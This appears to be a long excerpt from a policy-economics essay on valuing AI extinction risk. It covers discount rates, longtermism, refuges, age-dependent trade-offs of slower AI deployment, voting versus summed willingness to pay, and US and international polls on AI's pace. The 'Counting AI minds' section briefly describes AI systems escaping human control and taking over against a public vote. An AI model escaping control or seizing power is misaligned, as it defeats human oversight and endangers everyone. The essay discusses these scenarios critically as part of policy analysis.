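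US agencies discount future lives. According to Shulman and Thornley, the EPA uses rates of 2% and 3%, while the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. Saving one person today counts as much as saving 19 people in 100 years at a 3% rate, or more than 860 at 7%.

Critics object that the growth part of the rate is a reason to discount dollars, not lives. If people in 2126 are ten times as rich, another $1,000 will do less for them than for someone today, but dying will be just as bad. Because they are richer, they would also pay more for safety. With the figures behind the 3.1% rate, the dollar value of a life rises by 3% a year, which leaves a net discount on lives of about 0.1%. An analyst who applies 3.1% to a constant VSL makes future people's deaths count for less because those people will be richer.

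Pure time preference is also hard to defend across generations. A person may care less about their own life at 80 than at 40, and that is arguably their business, but it is no reason to care less about someone else's death because it comes later. The best defence is that living people do care less about their remote descendants, and a government that represents the living should do the same. Under this argument, future people count only through the preferences of the living.

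Agencies also justify discounting by opportunity cost. At 3% interest, $520,000 invested today grows to $10 million in 100 years, which could then pay to save a life. This argument works for pollution if somebody actually makes the investment and leaves it alone for a century, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to spend the money.

The chance of extinction is the least controversial part of the discount rate, and Jones points out that risks other than AI can enter his model through that rate. But the analyst shouldn't count the AI risk under study in both the rate and the benefit. The chance of extinction from other causes matters a great deal when the other parts of the rate are zero. Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% a year cuts the future from the equivalent of 33 generations to 16, so people who expect other disasters have less reason to pay to prevent one caused by AI.

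### Leaving the long-term future to citizens

At the 0.1% rate, the country should be willing to pay up to $67 trillion to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000. If the average income is $80,000, that is more than eight years of the country's total income. Shulman and Thornley call this problem overshooting. Longtermists are particularly concerned with making the long-term future go well, and one of their main arguments is that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on that premise would have to impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk.

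Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do if it based its policy on the longtermist premise. It could pay researchers large salaries not to develop technologies with even a very small risk of ending humanity. It could also build self-sustaining colonies whose residents would have no contact with the outside world and would train to restart civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't adopt such a policy because voters would soon remove them. They recommend that governments instead fund the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, which would already mean spending much more than they do now.

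They also think this would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a strict longtermist policy, for two reasons. The measures that best protect the future, such as AI safety research and early detection of new diseases, are also good ways of saving people alive today. And each additional measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that it then ends civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape, which removes half a percentage point of risk. If an early-warning system has already halved the chance that an escaped disease ends civilization, safer laboratories remove only a quarter of a point.

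Some measures protect future generations but do little for people alive today. The main example is a refuge, a large shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. If a refuge in the example country saved 10,000 people from a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening, it would save 200 expected lives, worth $2 billion. The refuge could easily cost more than that, even though those 10,000 people might allow humanity to recover instead of going extinct.

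Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges with whatever citizens are willing to contribute for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Their proposal draws on the law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people are worse off when a government violates their moral commitments, and that cost-benefit analysis should include what people would pay to uphold those commitments. In one precedent, the US Department of Justice defended a rule on access to buildings partly on the grounds that its benefits would exceed its costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each to help those who do.

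Bergstrom's argument that pure altruism cancels out doesn't apply here, because future people don't pay for a refuge that the living build. They would pay, however, if the government borrowed the money and left them the debt.

The $5 a year is an illustration of modest concern, not a survey result. Over ten years it adds up to $50 a person. At a uniform VSL, the safety programme falls short by $500 a person, so citizens' concern would have to be ten times as large, or $50 a year, to close that gap. Jones's term is equivalent to $2,000 a year.

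### The longtermist reply

A longtermist can answer that a government could give future people some weight and cap what it takes from the living. The safety programme would pass a cost-benefit test if the government counted only a fortieth of one future generation, and it would cost each citizen $500 more than their own safety is worth to them. Voters put up with larger sums for roads they never use. So the democratic objection, though strong against spending $67 trillion, is weak against this programme.

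Even if ordinary cost-benefit analysis reduces risk almost as much as a stricter policy would, the remaining difference can matter a great deal to a longtermist. Suppose the stricter policy would cut the risk by another 1 in 100,000. In the example country, that extra reduction is worth $10 billion to the living, but about $670 billion to a planner who counts 33 future generations.

Longtermists can also object to measuring future people's claims by living people's generosity. An empire that protected a colony only as far as its own voters were willing to pay would be treating the colonists unfairly, and future people, unlike the colonists, can't even protest. Shulman and Thornley give the practical answer that longtermists are free to persuade their fellow citizens, as environmentalists have done since the 1960s, and that the government should spend more as people come to care more. They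 want longtermists to commit, even in private, to asking the government for no more than citizens are willing to pay, partly out of respect for other citizens and partly because a movement that people suspect of wanting to sacrifice them will have no influence. That is good advice for a political movement, but it doesn't show that the amount citizens are willing to pay is the right one.

Some arguments against human extinction appeal to the past instead of the future. S. J. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek argue that earlier generations made sacrifices that would lose their point if humanity ended. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) replies that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that their argument assumes without support that coming into existence is an important benefit. If she is right, the appeal to the past doesn't avoid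 the dispute over person-affecting views.

### When the living gain and the unborn lose

People not yet born have more to lose from a hasty AI launch than living people do, and less to gain. Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life, and the country can launch now with a 10% risk of extinction or in 35 years with a 1% risk. For simplicity, everyone otherwise lives exactly as long as expected, which is 80 years for people not yet born.

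| Person | Expected years if launched now | Expected years if launched in 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| Aged 50 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| Aged 75 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| Average of the living | 50.8 | 44.2 |
| Born 40 years from now | 90.0 | 99.0 |

The 50-year-olds and 75-year-olds would die before the later launch, so 60 million of the 100 million citizens do better if the launch happens now. The average living person also does better. Someone born in 40 years gets the longer life either way, as long as humanity survives, so they are better off with the later, safer launch. With one future generation as large as the present population, waiting becomes better once a year of a future person's life counts for more than about 72% as much as a year of a living person's. With two such generations, the threshold is about 36%.

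A vote or a sum of individual payments would leave out that last row. The living could represent it through concern for their grandchildren, but the older groups would then be giving up 15 or more of their own expected years. The government could also have future people contribute by borrowing to fund safety and leaving them to repay the debt, which they would owe only if humanity survived. Whether this is fair again depends on the person-affecting view. If existence is a benefit, future people would be paying a small amount for a better chance of it, but otherwise they would be paying to protect other people.

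### Counting AI minds

Impersonal totals raise a further problem if AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. In the example country, reducing extinction risk by 1 in 1,000 is worth $3.0 trillion because extinction would mean the loss of a future human generation. If the machines that replaced people had happy lives worth $2.0 trillion on the same scale, the programme's value would fall back to $1.0 trillion. If their lives were worth more than $3.0 trillion, extinction would count as the better outcome.

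The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, treats this as a reason to reject impartial totals altogether. AI minds might turn resources into well-being so efficiently that a utilitarian would give them 99.99% of everything. He accepts that utilitarians at AI companies may not want humanity to die out, but fears they would risk it for a vast number of happy machines. He imagines the public voting to keep people in control and utilitarian employees releasing AI systems that take over anyway. He calls it "profoundly undemocratic" to let utilitarianism guide AI.

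His evidence about the people involved is thin. He cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, but this is one person's impression rather than a survey result. Many of the others he names have social or professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but those ties don't show what they would do in a crisis.

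Utilitarians also have a reply to the argument itself. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be happy, and if they can, they might suffer instead. A system that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it had, and there is little reason to expect those to include anyone's well-being, even that of other machines. An impartial planner who took these doubts seriously would probably still pay a great deal to prevent a takeover. The reply is weaker if the planner is confident that the machines would flourish, which is the case Hendrycks has in mind.

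His alternative, Eigenism, weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. It would protect humanity from replacement by machines, but it would also reduce the weight on humans born centuries from now, who are only remotely connected to anyone alive today. It needs a further rule to stop people from discounting foreigners or other races on the same grounds. A planner could instead count all human lives equally and exclude AI minds, as Jones's term in effect does, but would then have to explain why a mind that could suffer should count for nothing.

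## Deciding when collective preferences should override individual willingness to pay

A planner overrides living citizens' willingness to pay by giving future people more weight than those citizens do. Governments also have other reasons for putting a collective judgement first, and some of these depart much further from what people want than others do.

The usual starting point is still to add up individual values, because this leaves each trade-off to the person who has to live with it. A 75-year-old who values the safety programme's protection at $6,000 might rather spend her $10,500 on a carer or a warmer house, and she knows more about that than an official does. The method also limits officials' discretion, because they have to count a measure's cost and show that people would pay for it, rather than fund it just because they like it.

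The case for relying on individual willingness to pay is weaker for a public good than for private purchases. As Beeson points out, the government chooses one level of provision and the taxes to pay for it, so citizens can't choose for themselves. If people care about others, asking them only about their own safety also leaves out part of what they want.

An analyst can use a different figure from the amount people say they would pay without overriding their preferences, if they would accept that figure as their own after seeing the facts. In that case, the analyst has only measured their preferences better. The analyst overrides their preferences if the decision goes against what they would still want after seeing the facts.

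### People who misjudge the odds

Suppose a woman with a VSL of $10 million believes the safety programme would cut her risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and so would pay $100 for it. If the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, an analyst can use $10,000 instead. This keeps her VSL and corrects only her belief about the risk reduction. The new figure measures her preferences better, provided she would change her answer after seeing the evidence.

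That condition is fairly easy to meet for traffic accidents, because officials can show people the number of deaths. It is much harder to meet for AI. The middle half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 25%, so an official who corrects the public is taking a side in a dispute among experts. A small correction can also change the result. With VSLs that vary by age, the safety programme passes if it cuts the risk by 1.1 in 1,000 but fails if it cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000. Showing the result at several probabilities is more honest than choosing one and treating all other estimates as mistaken.

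Some answers that look like mistakes are preferences. A person may fear a shared catastrophe more than the same expected number of separate deaths, or may mind a danger more because a company imposed it on her. An analyst who replaced her answer with a count of expected deaths would be overriding her preference rather than correcting a mistake in arithmetic.

### People who would pay if everyone had to

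In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin argued that people who save little for future generations on their own may still want a law requiring everyone to save more, because one person's savings hardly affect the future but everyone's combined savings can. In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), Amartya Sen distinguished two situations in which people would welcome such a law.

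Suppose the safety programme cost $1,050 per person, a tenth of its actual price. The table shows what a 25-year-old who values the protection at $9,000 would gain or lose. In the last row, she would also pay $1,500 to avoid feeling like a cheat.

| Her choice | Everyone else pays | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | +$7,950 | −$1,050 |
| She keeps the money and feels no guilt | +$9,000 | $0 |
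| She keeps the money and feels guilty if others paid | +$7,500 | $0 |

If she would feel no guilt about free-riding, she free-rides whether or not the others pay. Sen called this the isolation paradox, which only compulsion can solve. If she would feel guilty, she prefers to pay as long as the others do. Sen called this the assurance problem, and confidence that the others will pay is enough to solve it. Either way, she wants a law that makes everyone pay, because it leaves her $7,950 better off than if nobody paid.

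Marglin's argument doesn't increase the $960 billion that people would pay for their own safety, because that sum already assumes that the programme goes ahead and protects everyone. At the actual charge of $10,500, a 25-year-old would lose $1,500 even if everybody else paid in full. The argument matters more for concerns that people can't act on alone, such as the welfare of later generations. A citizen might give nothing to a fund for the year 2126 and still vote for a tax that pays for one. We can find out by asking what she would pay if everyone else had to pay too. If the average citizen would add $900 on those terms, the programme would break even.

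Without an actual answer to that question, the argument can justify almost any tax. Suppose a woman values a dollar spent on future people at a thousandth of a cent, so she would never donate one. If a law made all 100 million citizens give a dollar each, future people would get $100 million, which on this reasoning is worth $1,000 to her. The Greensboro survey showed that people's actual answers don't rise in proportion to the numbers in this way.

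### Citizens and buyers

In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff made the more radical argument that analysts shouldn't put a price on people's judgements about what is right for the community. He described asking his students about a plan to build a Disney ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many of them would have enjoyed going there, and hardly any planned to visit the wilderness, yet almost all of them opposed the resort. They were judging as citizens rather than as buyers, and they thought the country should leave the valley alone. Sagoff concluded that people should test such judgements by argument, much as a jury tests a claim of guilt.

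Applied to AI, the distinction explains why a 50-year-old might pay only $12,000 for her own protection and still think it wrong for any company to risk everyone's lives. Her willingness to pay doesn't measure that belief because it covers only her own safety. A policy based on the belief would satisfy one of her preferences, but it would override those of a neighbour who rejects her view and has to pay anyway.

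The best reply to Sagoff is that citizens must still consider what a programme costs. The students could save the valley by giving up only a ski trip, but the safety programme takes $1.05 trillion from other uses. If there were enough measures as cheap per life saved as airbags, the same money would save far more lives. A citizen who supports the programme on principle should be able to justify that choice to the people those measures would have saved. Sagoff's argument is a good reason to ask people for their judgement of the programme as well as how much they would pay for it, but they should still be told what it costs.

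Beeson's citizen setting, which draws on the economist John Harsanyi's idea of a veil of ignorance, is one way to make people consider both sides. In the example country, someone who doesn't know her own position has a 40% chance of being 25, a 40% chance of being 50 and a 20% chance of being 75. If a dollar is equally useful to her at every age, the programme's protection is worth

0.4 × $9,000 + 0.4 × $12,000 + 0.2 × $6,000 = $9,600,

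so she would refuse to pay $10,500. This is simply the $960 billion divided by the population, so the veil alone doesn't change the result. It does reveal what slower deployment asks of people. The measure lowers her chance of surviving the next ten years by 0.2 per 1,000 and lengthens her expected life by about a week. Whether she accepts it depends on which of those matters more to her.

### Goods that deserve support whatever people want

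The economist Richard Musgrave used the term "merit goods" for things a government provides because it thinks people ought to have them, even if they would buy less themselves. His examples in *The Theory of Public Finance* (1959) included school meals, subsidised housing and free education. He accepted that providing them interferes with what consumers want. This truly overrides individual preferences, since an official can call something a merit good even after fully informed people have turned it down.

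Many supposed merit goods have a more ordinary justification. Free schooling, for example, also benefits a child's future employers and neighbours, and children can't make decisions about schooling for themselves. An analyst should therefore ask whether better information, concern for others or the need for everyone to contribute explains the support for providing a good.

For AI, the remaining argument is that humanity's survival is worth protecting even if nobody alive would pay for it. Many people find that plausible, because the end of humanity would destroy every language, science and tradition. But the same reasoning can support opposite policies. One minister might justify funding the safety programme by calling survival a merit good, and her successor might justify an early launch by calling the conquest of ageing a merit good. The term "merit good" doesn't help citizens choose between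 these policies. There is a stronger case for counting safety-focused altruism, because it is at least a preference that some citizens hold and might pay for.

### What a vote counts and what a sum counts

In the example country, we saw that a vote can give a different result from adding up everyone's gains and losses. The table shows why by comparing the median citizen's gain or loss with the average, assuming people consider only their own safety and money. The median citizen is the one in the middle when everyone is ranked from biggest loser to biggest winner.

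| | Age 25 | Age 50 | Age 75 | Median citizen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety programme, flat charge of $10,500 | −$1,500 | +$1,500 | −$4,500 | −$1,500 | −$900 |
| Slower deployment, VSLs that vary by age | +$9,000 | +$6,000 | −$24,000 | +$6,000 | +$1,200 |
| Slower deployment, $10 million a life | +$10,000 | +$5,000 | −$40,000 | +$5,000 | −$2,000 |

A majority vote depends on the median person's gain or loss, while the sum of gains and losses depends on the average. That is why 60 million people vote against the safety programme, and why 80 million back slower deployment even though it leads to a net loss of 20,000 lives. The vote would be the same if each 75-year-old stood to lose ten times as much.

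A few unselfish voters can change the result. If just over a quarter of the 25-year-olds would accept their $1,500 loss for later generations, the safety programme would win the vote. Counting the $15 billion they would give up as part of total willingness to pay would still leave the programme $75 billion short. A vote can therefore give great influence to a modest concern held by people near the middle, while giving none to an intense concern held by a minority.

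### Ways to find a population preference

A referendum has the most authority, because every adult can take part and the result binds the people who chose it. Voters also have to pay any tax they approve. But they can only answer yes or no, and whoever writes the question can influence the result. A question about slower deployment that mentioned only the deaths it prevents would be accurate but badly misleading.

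A citizen survey is cheaper and can test several versions of a policy. For example, researchers could present the safety programme at $5,500, $8,500 and $10,500 to different random groups and see at what price support falls below half. The weakness is that respondents don't actually have to pay and may think about the subject only briefly.

A deliberative panel gives a randomly chosen group several days to hear witnesses and argue. This suits AI risk better than most subjects because people have little experience of it and struggle with small probabilities. The 25-year-olds on the panel would also have to defend slower deployment to the 75-year-olds in person. However, the organisers could sway the result through their choice of witnesses, and a panel of 100 could easily differ by ten percentage points from what the whole country would decide after the same discussions.

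Under expert rule, specialists make the decision. They are best placed to estimate how much a measure lowers the risk, but that knowledge doesn't determine how to weigh a young person's life against an old person's. In Platypus Economics, the economist Justin Wolfers makes a similar point about how to share the wealth AI might create. He says this is an ethical question, on which his doctorate gives his vote no more weight than anyone else's.

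These methods work best together. Experts can supply a range of probabilities, and a panel can use them to draft a policy and describe plainly who gains and who loses. The public can then accept or reject the policy in a vote or a large survey that states the cost.

### What publics say about AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". They also differed in whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

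People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. Where the aims differed, the result implies that people chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39%. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China.

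Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation", and the average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. After adjustment for other characteristics, people aged 65 and over scored 0.6 points higher than those under 35, and people with high incomes scored 0.6 points higher than those with low incomes. Yet the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker among respondents with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of these. Better-off people may therefore want AI regulated without wanting it slowed down, but Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test this, since they didn't ask about speed, extinction or what respondents would give up.

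Pollsters have asked Americans directly about the speed of AI development. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives the results by age. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, and Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) covers 5,119 adults who answered in February. In an older poll, described in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), Axios and Harris asked 2,123 adults whether companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time".

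| Poll | Answer | All adults | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Developing too fast | 64% | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Moving too fast | 71% | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Advancing too quickly | 63% | 61–65% in every age group | 61–65% in every age group |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Companies should go slowly | 77% | 74% (Generation Z) | 91% (Baby Boomers) |

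None of these questions included a downside to going slower. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters that came closer to a real trade-off. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Even in this poll, respondents gave up nothing personally by choosing caution. The polls are good evidence that most Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI, but they don't show that most would pay $10,500 to make it safer.

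They also don't show how many people have extinction in mind. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. A third saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs and 73% saw a high risk that it would hack secure computer systems. Someone who wants AI development slowed to save their job is asking for something different from the safety programme.

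There is even less evidence on income. In the YouGov poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they relied on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. That worry is a reason for poorer Americans to want a slower pace, but on Bostrom's account of their self-interest, they also have a reason to want a faster one. The published results on pace aren't broken down by income, so we can't tell from them which reason is stronger.

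### Whether older people want faster AI

In every poll in the table, at least 60% of the oldest group thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to go slowly. There is little sign, then, of the pattern we should see if people answered from narrow self-interest and expected AI to extend their lives, which is that the oldest would be the most eager for AI to move quickly.

The polls disagree about whether older people are slightly more or less cautious than the young. AP-NORC found older people less cautious, as Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports, but YouGov found them more cautious and Pew found almost no difference. AP-NORC's 10-point gap is weak evidence by itself because the poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and would be larger for each age group.

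Young people are more negative about AI's effect on society, which is a separate question from its speed. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. In the ABC poll, 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

Older people don't ask for speed, perhaps partly because few of them expect to benefit. When Pew asked how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, only 17% of people aged 65 and over expected a positive effect, while 28% expected a negative one and 29% weren't sure. Many of them won't live another 20 years. They may also doubt that the benefits will reach them. In the YouGov poll, fewer than a third of people aged 45 and over thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with 45% of those under 30.

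They may also be thinking about a different technology from the machines in Bostrom's argument, which could cure ageing. 77% of Americans aged 65 and over don't use chatbots, and only 20% have heard a lot about them. To many people, "AI" probably means a chatbot or a threat to somebody's job. The Los Angeles Times quotes a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will replace him. Older people may also put their grandchildren's safety ahead of their own chance of a cure, or not want to live much longer.

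The polls can't distinguish between these explanations. Older people who favor slower deployment have consented to the harm it does them only if they know it could delay a treatment they need. Researchers could tell half of the older respondents in a survey that slower deployment would lower their own chance of surviving the next ten years by 4 in 1,000 and raise a 25-year-old's by 1 in 1,000. If support was much lower in that half than among the others, the existing polls would be a poor guide to what older people want.

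### How an override can go wrong

A majority can use its votes to shift risk onto a minority, as the younger citizens do when they vote for slower deployment. They could reply that they are only refusing to gamble with their own lives, and that withholding a possible cure isn't the same as killing someone. That is a fair point about blame, but the 75-year-olds still die, so their deaths have to count in the decision.

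One check on the majority is to ask whether it would compensate the losers. A majority that could afford to do so but refuses probably cares more about its own safety than about fairness. With VSLs that vary by age, the majority could afford it. Suppose the government charged every younger person 90% of what slower deployment is worth to them, or $8,100 at age 25 and $5,400 at age 50. This would raise $540 billion, enough to pay each 75-year-old $27,000 for a loss they value at $24,000. Everyone would gain by their own standards, and paying in advance would ensure that those who die are compensated too. If every life is instead valued at $10 million, full compensation is impossible, because the younger groups gain $600 billion and the oldest lose $800 billion.

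Officials can also present their own values as the public's. They can choose the probability used to correct people's beliefs, declare their favourite project a merit good, or brief a panel until it agrees with them. They can leave out benefits too, as the EPA did when it stopped including the value of lives saved by cleaner air in its totals. *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, found that 67% of adults already had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Many people who want AI to slow down therefore don't trust the government, which would have to make that happen.

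About six in ten adults in the same survey also lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. If a country never makes a collective decision, the choice falls to AI developers rather than to individuals, and the developer most willing to take risks can expose everyone to them. A company can also choose caution without asking anybody. In September 2026, Pointer reports, OpenAI called off the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. That may well have been the right decision, but neither the people it protected nor any who might have benefited from the model had a say in it.

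A national vote has the same defect on a larger scale. If the example country's 100 million people approved a launch that endangered all 8 billion people alive, just over 1% of those at risk would have decided for the rest. International rules could give the others a voice, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in five of the seven countries they studied preferred such rules to national ones. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. These two countries lead in AI, so an international agreement would need support from the publics least keen on one.

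### A test for an override

A government that overrides individual willingness to pay should state its reason, show the evidence for it and identify who loses. Stating the reason lets people see whether the government is correcting a mistake or replacing their values. The evidence has to support that reason. For instance, a poll in which 64% think AI is moving too fast doesn't show that people would pay more for later generations. Identifying the losers lets them object, and lets the government change the charges or compensate them.

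The next table applies the test to the example country, using VSLs that vary by age. The safety programme fails the summed test, so approving it would be an override. Slower deployment passes both the summed test and the vote, so rejecting it would be an override.

| | Approving the safety programme | Rejecting slower deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Citizens would pay more for later generations if everyone had to contribute | Every life should count equally, and the measure costs 20,000 lives on balance |
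| Evidence needed | A survey or vote that states the full $10,500 charge | Sound estimates of both the AI risk and the deaths from delayed medicine |
| Losers | 25-year-olds by $1,500 and 75-year-olds by $4,500, unless their concern for later generations makes up for it | 25-year-olds, whose chance of survival is 1 per 1,000 lower, and 50-year-olds, whose chance is 0.5 per 1,000 lower |

The first override might only be a better measurement of individual willingness to pay. If the survey found that each citizen would pay the missing $900, the government would be giving people what they want. A lower charge for the 75-year-olds would deal with the largest loss.

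The second is a real override, because it puts an ethical rule above what 80 million people would vote for and pay for. Many people would accept it, since the rule is simple and protects a minority from a majority. But the evidence for it is weak. If the chance that the new treatments arrive on time is below about 83%, slower deployment saves lives on balance, so the same rule supports approving it.
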